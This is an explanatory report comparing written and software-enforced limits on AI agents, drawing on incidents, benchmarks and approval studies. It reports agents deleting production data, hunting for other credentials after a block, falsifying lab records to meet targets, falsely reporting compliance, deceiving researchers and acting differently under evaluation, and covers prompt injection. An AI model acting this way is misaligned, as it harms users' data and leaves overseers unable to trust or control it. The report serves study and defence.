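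The Replit case shows that an agent's account of an incident can be wrong, because the agent that produced the apology also gave Lemkin false information about whether he could recover his data. Futurism similarly warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. The deletion request is better evidence, since Crane and Railway published the same command. It shows what the agent did, but not whether the agent really believed it was deleting a staging volume.

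### Databases and missing rates

Several organisations collect incident reports, but mostly from the press. The OECD monitor's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. The summary lists "significant data loss", though it is dated the day the founder announced the recovery. The AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces a news article that dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although that Friday was the 24th. Such databases are useful for finding cases, but two entries that both derive from Crane's post don't corroborate each other.

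Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by a security company that sells products for controlling agents, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count can't be turned into a rate. Let $N$ be the number of tasks that agents carried out, $r$ the share that caused such damage, and $p$ the chance that a damaging case became public and entered the collection. The expected number of collected cases is

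$$n = N\,r\,p.$$

The 188 cases don't give a rate of damage unless we also know how many tasks agents carried out and what share of damaging cases came to light. If, hypothetically, agents carried out a billion tasks and 1% of damaging cases came to light, 188 cases would imply damage in about one task in 53,000. With ten billion tasks and half of damaging cases coming to light, it would be about one in 27 million. Reports keep coming, such as TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, about an alleged mass deletion by Claude Code, but a growing count may only mean that people are using agents more. Controlled tests can measure rates of rule-breaking because researchers count every attempt, including those in which the agent obeys.

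The four cases here are also an unusual sample. Three became known because a founder or an executive posted about them on social media, and the fourth because employees spoke to a newspaper. All four involved deletions or the loss of a service, which people notice quickly. If an agent had broken a written limit by copying confidential data to the wrong place, it might have gone unnoticed.

### Reporting duties and independent investigation

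Existing legal duties to report AI incidents would probably not have covered any of these cases. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, a category that does not automatically include coding agents. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". The law defines these mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a small company's lost bookings would not qualify.

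No body with the NTSB's powers examines the logs of agent incidents. Amazon reviewed the Kiro outage internally, and Railway published its own account of a failure that its design contributed to. To investigate the PocketOS deletion, an outsider would have needed the text sent to the model, the agent's record of its actions, and Railway's record of requests and permissions. Different companies probably hold these records, and each has an interest in how the public assigns blame.

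Investigators with independent access to logs could also find events that caused no harm, like the earlier swerves the NTSB found in the Mountain View driver's logs. A similar review of PocketOS could have shown whether the agent had previously used credentials from unrelated files without causing damage.

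## Controlled tests and usage records of AI agents under written limits

In controlled tests, AI agents break written rules in between 0% and about 90% of runs. The rate depends on the model, where the rule is written, and how hard the agent is pushed to finish. Software that checks each action can bring the rate close to zero, though agents sometimes complete less work as a result. Many products instead ask a person to approve actions, and the users of one leading coding agent approve nearly all of them.

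### Tasks that reward breaking a rule

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, built 40 scenarios in which an agent can hit a performance target by breaking a rule in its system prompt. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify, but the agent can edit patient files. One model, Minimax-M2.7, treated the other 25 patients' lab results as possible data entry errors and overwrote them all.

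Twelve models took the test, and a panel of four models judged which violations were intentional. Claude Opus 4.7 had no intentional violations in 80 runs. GPT-5.5 had them in 21% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Half the runs demanded that the model meet the target and half only mentioned it, which made less difference than one might expect. Grok's rate was 69% with the demand and 56% without it, while GPT-5.5 broke rules slightly more often without it. Because the test had only 40 scenarios, Opus's true rate of intentional violations could be as high as about 9%.

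*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for agents that test the security of websites. It included 30 tasks whose goal lay outside the area the agent had permission to touch. Eight models stayed inside that area in 34% to 87% of runs, and casual or formal wording of the limit made no significant difference.

An agent may stay within a limit only because it isn't capable enough to reach it, so Caldwell and colleagues also measured how well each model did with no limit. More capable models did not necessarily break limits more often. Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate on the unrestricted tasks was 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, and its rate of staying within its limits was 36 points higher.

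### Rules in documents and rules from the user

At work, an agent often finds a rule in a company document or on a tool's screen rather than in its instructions. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the rule's location matters. It used seven fictional organisations with staff directories, documents, chat and work tools, and 97 scenarios in which the agent could not fully meet the user's request without breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures but have only one. In one version the user stated the rule in the request, and in another it appeared only in an internal document that the request pointed to.

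The researchers ran each task with and without pressure to finish. The pressure consisted of standard instructions to keep working, a sentence telling the agent to see the task through, and up to six automatic reminders if it stopped early. Each reminder was labeled as not coming from the user. The table gives the average share of tasks in which 12 open models broke the rule.

| | Rule stated by the user | Rule in an internal document |
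|---|---|---|
| Without pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| With pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

The averages combine models with very different rates. Without pressure, six models broke the document rule in at least half of the tasks, and the other six did so in no more than 6.2%. With pressure, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

The agents that broke a rule had rarely overlooked it. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under pressure, the rule had appeared in the agent's context before the agent first used a work tool. In 87 of 98 sampled cases, another model judged that the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. So a model can break a rule that is in its context, which was hard to establish for the Replit agent.

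The user's version of the rule also named the items it covered, while an agent with only the document had to work those out from the tools. This may explain part of the gap between the two columns.

The most common way to break a rule, seen in 52 of 178 judged violations, was to use an exception option after the tool had refused the normal command. The internal documents specified when agents could use these options, but the tools only required them to enter a reason. The tools therefore enforced the rule only for normal commands, leaving it declared but unenforced for exceptions. Tesla's 45 mph cap had a similar gap, because drivers could exceed it by pressing the accelerator.

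A supervisor who relied on the agents' final reports would have missed many of the breaches. The six models with the most violations each disclosed the breach in at most 9 of their 19 or 20 judged runs. In 12 of its 20 judged runs, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied.

### From test rates to everyday rates

These tests force a choice between the goal and the rule, and Caldwell and colleagues call their violation rates an upper bound for that reason. Let $k$ be the share of an agent's real tasks in which the goal and a rule conflict, and $v$ the share of those in which the agent breaks the rule. Breaches of this kind then occur in a share

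$$k\,v$$

of all tasks. If, hypothetically, 1% of tasks involve such a conflict, gpt-oss-120b's rate under pressure would mean one breach in about 110 tasks, and GLM 5.3's would mean one in 10,000. None of these benchmarks measures $k$, so their results are better for comparing models than for predicting incidents.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on a more ordinary mix of tasks in business software. In 2,640 trials of tasks that included something the agent must not do, agents finished the job correctly without breaking a rule in 66.8%. They broke no rule in 644 of the 876 failed trials, so ordinary mistakes were much more common than breaches. They still broke a rule in 8.8% of all trials, which is a lot for a company that runs thousands of tasks a day.

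### Unread rules and better wording

Some agents never look at the rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four combinations of coding agent and model on open-source projects that have policies on AI-written contributions. Without a reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 runs. They committed 242 of their 248 violations without ever opening the file. Like drivers, agents can evidently break a limit because they never read it or despite knowing it.

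Reminding an agent of a rule it hasn't read, or quoting the rule to it, helps only when the agent can comply and still finish the task. When the disclosure rule was quoted to them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed its involvement in 77% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 76%. Where the project banned AI contributions, three of the four agents never withdrew, even when the ban was quoted word for word, and GPT-5.5 withdrew in only 10% of cases. When a step was reserved for humans, no agent left it for a human to do.

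For some models, compliance with a written policy depends heavily on its wording. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compared four phrasings of a policy in a project's rules file: a direct instruction, one with reasons, one with conditions, and a prohibition. Claude Opus 5 complied in 64% to 78% of runs, depending on the phrasing, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, complied in at most about 20% of runs, but they ran in different agent software from the Claude models, which may explain some of the difference. Deployers can improve compliance substantially by testing several phrasings, though Opus 5 still broke the policy in more than a fifth of runs with the best one.

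### The same tasks with the rule enforced

The most useful experiments run the same tasks twice, once with the rules only in the prompt and once with software also enforcing them. Nobody has published an equally controlled comparison for Autopilot's road limit.

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues gave four models 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. The prompt contained six rules on handling data. In the enforced version, a program between the agent and these systems also blocked forbidden actions and removed protected data from the replies. A run failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. Failures fell from 57.6% of runs with the prompt alone to 0.2% with enforcement.

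That comparison is a slightly unfair test of prompt rules. Protected data reached the agent in 52.1% of the runs with prompt rules alone, but an agent often can't tell that a record contains protected data until it has read it. Forbidden changes are a better test of obedience. They went through in 8.1% of runs with no rules, 5.5% with rules in the prompt, and none with enforcement. Prompt rules had a much larger effect on the agents' answers, cutting exact disclosures from 27.5% of runs to 3.7%.

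Enforcement also cut the share of tasks that agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. But 12 of the 71 tasks required something that the policy blocked or held for approval, so no agent could complete them under enforcement. If agents with only the prompt rules completed those 12 at their average rate, those tasks account for about 13 of the 18 points lost. The rest of the loss came from tasks that the policy allowed. Millstone and colleagues chose tasks in which the policy would usually intervene, so the loss in ordinary work should be smaller. They work at Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the system, so an independent replication would be useful.

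*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports similar comparisons for FORGE, a program that checks each action against rules written in a logic language. The table shows these results next to those of Millstone and colleagues.

| Test | Rule-breaking or successful attacks, prompt only → enforced | Tasks completed, prompt only → enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Company data (Millstone and colleagues) | 57.6% → 0.2% of runs | 79.1% → 60.9% |
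| Airline customer service (FORGE) | No rate given | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| Retail customer service (FORGE) | No rate given | 86.3% → 87.4% |
| Drug-safety research (FORGE) | 40 → 0 unauthorised database queries in 15 runs | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 |
| Malicious instructions planted in tool results (FORGE) | 14.1% → 0.9% of attacks | 83.7% → 62.5% |

Enforcement raised completion in customer service partly because, on that benchmark, an agent that cancels a booking against the airline's policy has usually failed the task too. If FORGE blocks the cancellation and explains why, the agent has a chance to act correctly instead. Among the combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one airline action, success rose by 31 percentage points. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Millstone and colleagues, by contrast,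 counted a task as fulfilled even if the agent broke a rule to finish it, so enforcement could only lower the completion rate on their measure.

The large loss in the last row arose instead because FORGE sometimes blocked legitimate actions. To defend against planted instructions, it had to determine whether the user had asked for an action and whether the action's target came from an acceptable source. A cruder rule, which stopped any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted content, cut completion to 33.2% and lowered successful attacks only from 0.9% to 0.6%. Enforcement interferes little with legitimate use when the software can easily recognise a breach, as with a road type on a map, and much more when it has to infer one from unclear evidence, as with faded lane markings.

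It also protects only against what the formal rules cover. Someone has to translate the company's policy into those rules and may leave out a condition. Some policies concern what the agent must offer or confirm during a conversation, which is awkward to express in code. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second model to read the whole dialogue and check such requirements, with modest improvements on retail and telecom tasks. This is weaker enforcement than a fixed rule because the second model can also make mistakes.

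Even a program that removes protected data can't stop an agent from guessing it. In four runs, Millstone and colleagues found that the agent's answer contained an exact protected email address the agent had never received. The agent had worked it out from the person's name and the company's usual address format.

### What developers report about newer models

These benchmarks don't cover the newest commercial models, so the developers' own tests are the best available guide to them. Those tests suggest large improvements. In realistic browsing and workplace settings, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions. In one OpenAI evaluation, GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra confirmation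 steps and automated review further reduced these outcomes for both models. Without a baseline, the 89% figure doesn't show how often they still occur. It could describe a fall from 10% to 1.1% or from 1% to 0.11%.

Progress has not been steady, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. By the end of the month it had confirmed it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The shelved model had tried to act beyond its assigned tasks and to deceive researchers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than with GPT-6 Astra. In two tests,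 though, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work.

Li and colleagues found the same unevenness across the industry. The violation rate rose between older and newer models in four product families and fell in five. A deployer that relies on a model to obey written limits therefore has to retest it after every model update. A read-only credential, however, prevents an agent from using it to change data, whichever model the agent runs on.

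Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was under evaluation. If such a model follows its limits more closely during tests, the published rates of rule-breaking are too low. They could also be too high, since a model that takes a scenario for a game may break rules it would otherwise follow.

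Developers also choose which results to publish. OpenAI disclosed the unflattering result about obstacles, but outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra mainly from press reports, and most of the detailed public figures come from models that passed.

### What users approve

The best data on human oversight come from a study of Claude Code that Anthropic published in February 2026. According to The Decoder's summary, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

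Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, which is plausible because a person who approves every step in advance has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The higher interruption rate suggests that at least some experienced users are still watching. But people who reach 750 sessions are probably those who trusted the agent from the start, so the figures don't show that experience itself makes users more permissive. Interrupting also works only if the user has time to act, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

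Many users remove some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to constant requests. A sandbox avoids the problem but takes work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring.

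When prompts do appear, users approve 97% of them. This figure alone says almost nothing about attention, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Let $q$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $s$ the share of dangerous ones that the user rejects, and $w$ the share of harmless ones that the user rejects. The approval rate is

$$A = 1 - q\,s - (1-q)\,w.$$

Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and users reject 3% of the harmless ones. A user who rejects every dangerous prompt would then approve 96.9% of all prompts, compared with 97.0% for a user who approves every dangerous one.

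Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't click "yes" to everything. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so this rate doesn't prove they would notice a dangerous command.

Measuring $s$ requires showing users a dangerous command and seeing what they do. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts.

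An approval click is therefore about as poor a measure of attention as torque on a steering wheel. Research on vigilance would also predict the decline over a session, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

The exact figure may be too pessimistic. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and a developer might read a command more carefully before running it on a live database. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run the study, since it was about to replace most of the prompts with auto mode, an automated review that lets the agent work longer without a person. No independent study of the question seems to exist. Even so, careful reviewers would have to be several times better than these testers to catch most dangerous commands when prompted.

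Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also compared the two methods in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. At the level of damage to a production system, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm across all use.

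In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. After three risky-looking actions in a row are blocked, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users may take a prompt more seriously when they seldom see one, but Anthropic's experiment did not test that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

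## Applying the vehicle findings to an agent deployment

The vehicle record supports a fairly narrow argument for enforcement. Tesla knew and stated which roads Autopilot was meant for, and the car could use map data to distinguish types of road, but Tesla relied on drivers to stay within the limit. Under those conditions, leaving the limit in a manual is hard to defend. Many limits on agents meet the same conditions. For example, a shop might tell its support agent never to refund more than €100. The shop knows the limit and its payment software can read the amount, but if the rule is only in the prompt, the shop is relying on the agent and its supervisors to respect it.

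Enforcement matters more for agents than for cars because a human may not be present and the agent may encounter hostile text. On the other hand, an agent can read its own rules, which makes enforcement somewhat less important. Some limits on agents are impossible to enforce because it is hard to detect what a task really is.

### Four differences between agents and cars

Tesla's manual could limit how Autopilot was used only if the driver followed it, whereas an agent has the rule in its prompt and often follows it. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on requests designed to make it break a policy, such as a cap on transfers. It carried out a forbidden action in more than 98% of these cases without the policy in its prompt, and in 13% to 15% with it. A written rule therefore restrains an agent much more than a manual restrains a car. This weakens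 the case for enforcing limits when a breach does little harm and is easy to undo, but hardly affects it when one breach could wipe out a database.

**It is harder to detect what a task is for than what type of road a car is on.** A map shows whether a highway has driveways, but an agent often has nothing to look up that shows a task's purpose. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studied a related problem, in which the agent can't see the facts that determine whether an action is allowed. Agents broke the policy in 286 of 300 risky runs. Adding the organisation's rules to the prompt, while still withholding those facts, reduced this to 122 runs (41%).

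Enforcement won't help if no software has the missing fact either, except by blocking the whole class of action. If a database holds the fact, enforcement may work much better than a prompt. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested agents on a case where an airline customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents handled the case correctly in all 16 runs when software checked the booking before every cancellation, but in at most one in 16 without that check.

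A Level 2 car has someone in the driver's seat, however inattentive, but an agent may run overnight on a schedule with nobody there to answer a permission prompt. The operator then has to decide in advance what the agent may do, which strengthens the case for enforcing those limits. The closest vehicle parallel is Level 4, where the system enforces its own operating domain.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent with no human approval but a well-tested way of stopping can be safer than one whose human backup is unreliable. The paper is a working draft from the non-profit MLCommons, and it proposes a framework but does not test it.

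**Hostile text can steer the agent.** Prompt injection lets an attacker plant instructions that compete with an agent's rules, whereas a bystander can't rewrite a Tesla's manual. This difference also strengthens the case for enforcement. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which an attacker already controls everything the agent tries to do. Under that assumption, a rule in the prompt gives no protection, so any protection has to come from checks outside the model.

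### The NTSB's requests in agent terms

The NTSB's requests to carmakers and regulators carry over fairly directly.

| Request for vehicles | Equivalent for an agent | How to tell whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use to the conditions the system was designed for | Software blocks actions, amounts and accounts outside the stated domain | A tester attempts a forbidden action and it fails |
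| Sense whether the driver is engaged | The deployer measures whether people examine what they approve | Reviewers catch deliberate errors placed among the requests |
| Verify the safeguards independently | An outside assessor tests the agent as the deployer has configured it | The assessor can repeat the tests after a change |
| Record data that outsiders can read | The system logs every attempted action in a documented format, along with the total number of tasks | An investigator can reconstruct an incident without the vendor's help |

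Hsu and colleagues give the most detailed plan for meeting these requests. For each agent, a bank would state how much the agent does on its own, its operating domain (they borrow the term from driving), its permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around it. Testers could then try to disprove each part of the statement.

Hsu and colleagues propose checks on human approval that address the weakness of Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor. The bank deploying the agent would examine how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It would also test whether reviewers catch wrong but harmless proposals, which software would intercept before they took effect. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the bank has to classify the agent as more autonomous, even if its settings require human approval. This testing is close to running Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment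 continuously on real reviewers. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established what catch rate is good enough, and that employers could misuse the results to punish staff.

They propose three levels of verification. At Level 1, the bank compiles a statement from its documents and settings without running the agent. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. A Level 1 statement is little more than a declared limit, although compiling one could reveal that a credential can write data when the policy allows only reading.

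A change to the model, tools or credentials can void the statement, which partly addresses NHTSA's objection about changes after sale. Agents should also be easier to test than map-restricted cars, because a deployer can usually give an assessor a copy of the agent connected to fake accounts.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that logs a permission decision for every action an agent attempts, then the start and end of every action that runs. The paper presents a design and three worked cases, but no measurements. Logging only errors would miss many failures. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with a cheap model, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Investigators would also need a count of uneventful tasks to calculate a failure rate.

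### Enforcement points outside the model

A deployer can enforce limits at several points that the model doesn't control:

| Enforcement point | How it stops an action | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The outside service rejects anything the agent's account or token does not permit | Harmful uses of a permitted action, or a broader credential that the agent finds elsewhere |
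| Tool permissions | Software withholds a tool, or checks the details of each call before running it | The same action through a more general tool, such as a shell |
| Network rules | A firewall or proxy allows connections only to named sites | Data sent to a permitted site |
| Spending caps | The payment service refuses a payment above a set amount or running total | Wrong payments below the cap |
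| Separate environments | The agent works on a copy, away from live data | Mistakes that someone later publishes to the live system |

Withholding a tool is the simplest of these to test. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave models the same 200 tasks with no guidance, with a list of authorised tools in the prompt, and with the unauthorised tools removed. Removal reduced unauthorised choices to zero, which is almost true by definition because software can't run a tool it has withheld. For what appears to be the same experiment, *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports unauthorised choice rates of 48.5% to 68.5% without the list in the prompt and 4% to 37% with it. The spread with the list is more informative, because it shows that a rule one model follows may not work with another.

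Withholding tools can't stop a refund agent from making the wrong refund, because the agent needs a refund tool to do its job. All the violations in Shang and colleagues' tests used a permitted tool. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that can send money. It needs that ability when the user asks it to refund someone, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow payments in both cases or in neither.

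The Sapien system writes a separate policy for each task. Before the agent starts, another model writes the rules from only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so planted text in an email can't influence it. Ordinary software then checks each step against the rules. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the rules require the agent to list the transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount that appear in the list.

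In tests that assumed an attacker controlled the agent, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on a benchmark of short tasks, compared with 83% to 87% for a list of allowed tools. On a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks used tools the task needed, Sapien ruled out 65% and the list 32%. Those two figures come from the only model that ran the full set. Sapien's policies also contain mistakes, because a model writes them. One policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel" when the database listed it as "London Luxury".

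### Refusing, handing over and stopping

A block is only part of a safeguard, because something has to happen to the task afterwards.

**Refusing** an action works well when the agent can find a permitted way to finish. Reddy and colleagues' software returned a reason with each refusal, which may have helped agents change course. In one task, though, the agent kept hitting the same block and failed all five attempts. An agent may also look for a way around the block, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched for another credential. After an action is blocked, Jin and colleagues' software tells the model not to try other means, but that instruction is itself a written limit, so narrow credentials are better protection.

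**Handing over** to a person is often easier for an agent than for a car. A driver may have only a second or two to take control, while an agent handling a refund request can usually leave it in a queue until morning. The person still needs to know what the agent has done and why it stopped. Hsu and colleagues suggest measuring how long the person takes to respond and to gain competent control, and what information is lost in the handover.

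An agent has to be designed to stop safely, because stopping partway through a task can cause harm. If it stops after paying a refund but before recording it, another agent might pay the refund again. Autopilot had a similar problem when it stopped in a live traffic lane. A deployer therefore needs to decide which steps the agent must finish together and which it can undo.

A system that leaves its operating domain doesn't always have to stop completely. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking during a task whether conditions are still inside the domain. If they aren't, the system can restrict the plan, hand over to a human, or move to a "minimal risk condition", a term from automated driving for a stable stopped state. In the paper's example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, one of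 which is temporarily off limits. The software blocks that visit and allows the other two. This is a position paper, and its numbers are illustrative.

Caps on effort can also trigger a stop. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, recommends budgets for tool calls, time and risk, and says an agent that uses one up must stop, escalate or roll back. Such a budget can catch an agent stuck in a loop for reasons nobody foresaw, because it doesn't depend on recognising what has gone wrong.

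The check may crash. Reddy and colleagues let the action proceed in that case so that a bug doesn't block legitimate work. Jin and colleagues block an action when the agent's authority is unclear. Blocking is the better default for payments and deletions, which are hard to reverse, but an agent can still draft a reply after a crash if a person will read it anyway.

### An invented example: the refund agent

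Suppose a shop's agent handles 10,000 refund tasks a month, and 3% of them fall outside its limits. That makes 300 tasks the agent should decline and 9,700 it should complete. The limits are in its prompt, and the model obeys them 98% of the time. Let $N$ be the number of tasks, $g$ the share outside the limits, and $v$ the share of those that the agent carries out anyway. The number of breaches a month is

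$$N\,g\,v = 10{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.02 = 6.$$

The count of six breaches doesn't measure how large each one is. If the €100 limit is written but not enforced, a misplaced decimal point could turn a €90 refund into one of €9,000.

Suppose three of the six breaches are refunds above €100. Two go to customers who bought the item too long ago and lied about the date, and one goes to a customer who falsely said the item arrived broken.

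A payment credential capped at €100 stops the three oversized refunds, regardless of what the prompt contains or how the model interprets it. The cap has to apply to the total for each order, because otherwise the agent could pay €270 in three instalments of €90. It doesn't stop refunds to the customers who lied, but it limits each of those losses to €100. Software that checks the purchase date before each payment stops two more refunds. The last refund still goes through because the shop's records don't show whether the item arrived broken.

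The 98% figure is probably too high when customers lie. A model can't follow a rule against paying false claims if it can't tell that a claim is false. The true number of refunds paid on false claims could be well above one, and the shop might never find out.

The shop could add a filter, a second model that reviews each task and blocks suspicious ones. If it wrongly blocked 1% of the 9,700 proper tasks, it would stop 97 customers a month from getting a refund they are owed. At five minutes each, staff would spend about eight hours reviewing those cases. With the cap and the date check already in place, the filter could prevent only one known breach, worth at most €100. The filter would be much easier to justify if there were no cap and a single mistake could cost thousands.

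Measured error rates are higher than that invented 1%. The filter that Shang and colleagues trained let a forbidden action through in about 8% of the cases designed to cause one, and blocked 6% to 7.5% of proper actions. At 7.5%, the shop's filter would stop about 730 proper refunds a month. The unfiltered agent with the policy in its prompt did worse on both measures, refusing about 9% of proper requests. Half the test cases were violations and all were built around the policies, so the rates for ordinary customers could be quite different.

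### Which limits to enforce, monitor or leave in writing

The refund example suggests a way to sort an agent's limits. If software can check whether an action would break a limit before the action happens, the deployer can enforce that limit. If a violation can be detected only afterwards, or only across many cases, the deployer can monitor for it. Limits that depend on judgement, or on facts nobody has recorded, can only be stated in writing.

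| Limit on the refund agent | Treatment | Mechanism | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most €100 per order | Enforce | Capped payment credential | Staff decide on larger refunds |
| Money goes only to the original card | Enforce | Check in the payment service | Hold the refund and contact the customer |
| Purchase falls within the return period | Enforce | Database lookup before payment | Hold the refund if the database is unavailable |
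| No customer makes repeated false claims | Monitor | Alert on unusual numbers of claims | Staff review that customer's later refunds |
| Staff read the cases they approve | Monitor | Deliberate errors placed among the cases | Shorter queues or a second reviewer |
| The agent declines implausible stories | Leave in writing | Prompt | The cap limits the loss, and staff audit a sample |
| The agent treats hardship cases fairly | Leave in writing | Prompt | Hand the case to a person |

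The payment cap in the first row also reduces the harm from failures in the later rows. The shop can let the model judge a customer's story because the cap keeps the cost of each mistake low. An agent that could make unlimited payments would need far more reliable judgement.

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on what it finds in time. An alert about repeated claims can prevent next week's refund, but not one that has already been issued. Monitoring alone is too late for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting a backup. If a deployer can't enforce the limit on such an action, it should consider not giving the agent the ability to take it.

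### Objections to enforcement

Enforcement sometimes makes agents less useful, but the loss can be small. With Sapien, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 short tasks than without it. Like FORGE in customer service, Reddy and colleagues' checks made agents more successful, raising GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. In *SOCpilot* (2026), checks on AI-written plans for responding to security incidents removed actions that needed approval without reducing how much of the task the plans covered.

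*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), however, tested similar checks on the same family of benchmarks, tau2-bench, and found no significant effect. This may be because some tools already block forbidden actions, so the checks add little. Reddy and colleagues also saw no clear benefit on retail tasks, where the tools already blocked such actions.

A badly written check can do harm by blocking legitimate actions, and Bensalem and colleagues concede that a sufficiently cautious safety layer could stop an agent from doing anything. In Reddy and colleagues' audit, the check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, but the check on baggage was right only 2 of 42 times. A deployer could find such errors by first having a new check record what it would block, without blocking anything.

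**Users may switch to less restricted tools.** This is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured how often it happens. Many Claude Code users have chosen a mode that skips permission checks, and a Ford driver who leaves BlueCruise's mapped roads can continue in the system's less restricted mode. The risk depends on where the limit is enforced. An employee can avoid a restriction in one agent's software by opening another agent, but a cap on the payment account applies to every agent that uses the account.

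The cap still fails if employees can connect their own, broader credentials to an unapproved agent. The deployer has to control those credentials too, and grant legitimate exceptions quickly enough that people don't feel they need a workaround.

**A partial restriction creates false confidence.** BlueCruise's partial restriction shows the danger, and some proposed agent safeguards also have gaps that are easy to overlook. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) recommends restricting agents to named websites and blocking clicks on buttons with words like "refund" or "delete" unless the user confirms. A rule that looks for "refund" could miss a button labelled "Issue credit". The paper's agent completed 45 of 53 benchmark challenges, but that result measures its ability, not whether the limits hold.

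Jin and colleagues' example of a support agent has a subtler gap because the model supplies the confidence score that the limit depends on. The software does block any reply to a customer that scores below 0.9, but a model that is wrong and confident, or under an attacker's influence, can still pass the check. The deployer would do better to base the rule on something the model can't set, such as the type of ticket or the customer's account status.

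When a partial restriction risks creating false confidence, describing it accurately is better than removing it. Hsu and colleagues propose that each bank list what its tests did not cover, and that an agent's overall assurance be rated by its weakest part. Under that rule, an agent with independently tested payment limits would not get a high rating if nobody had checked whether its human reviewers were paying attention.
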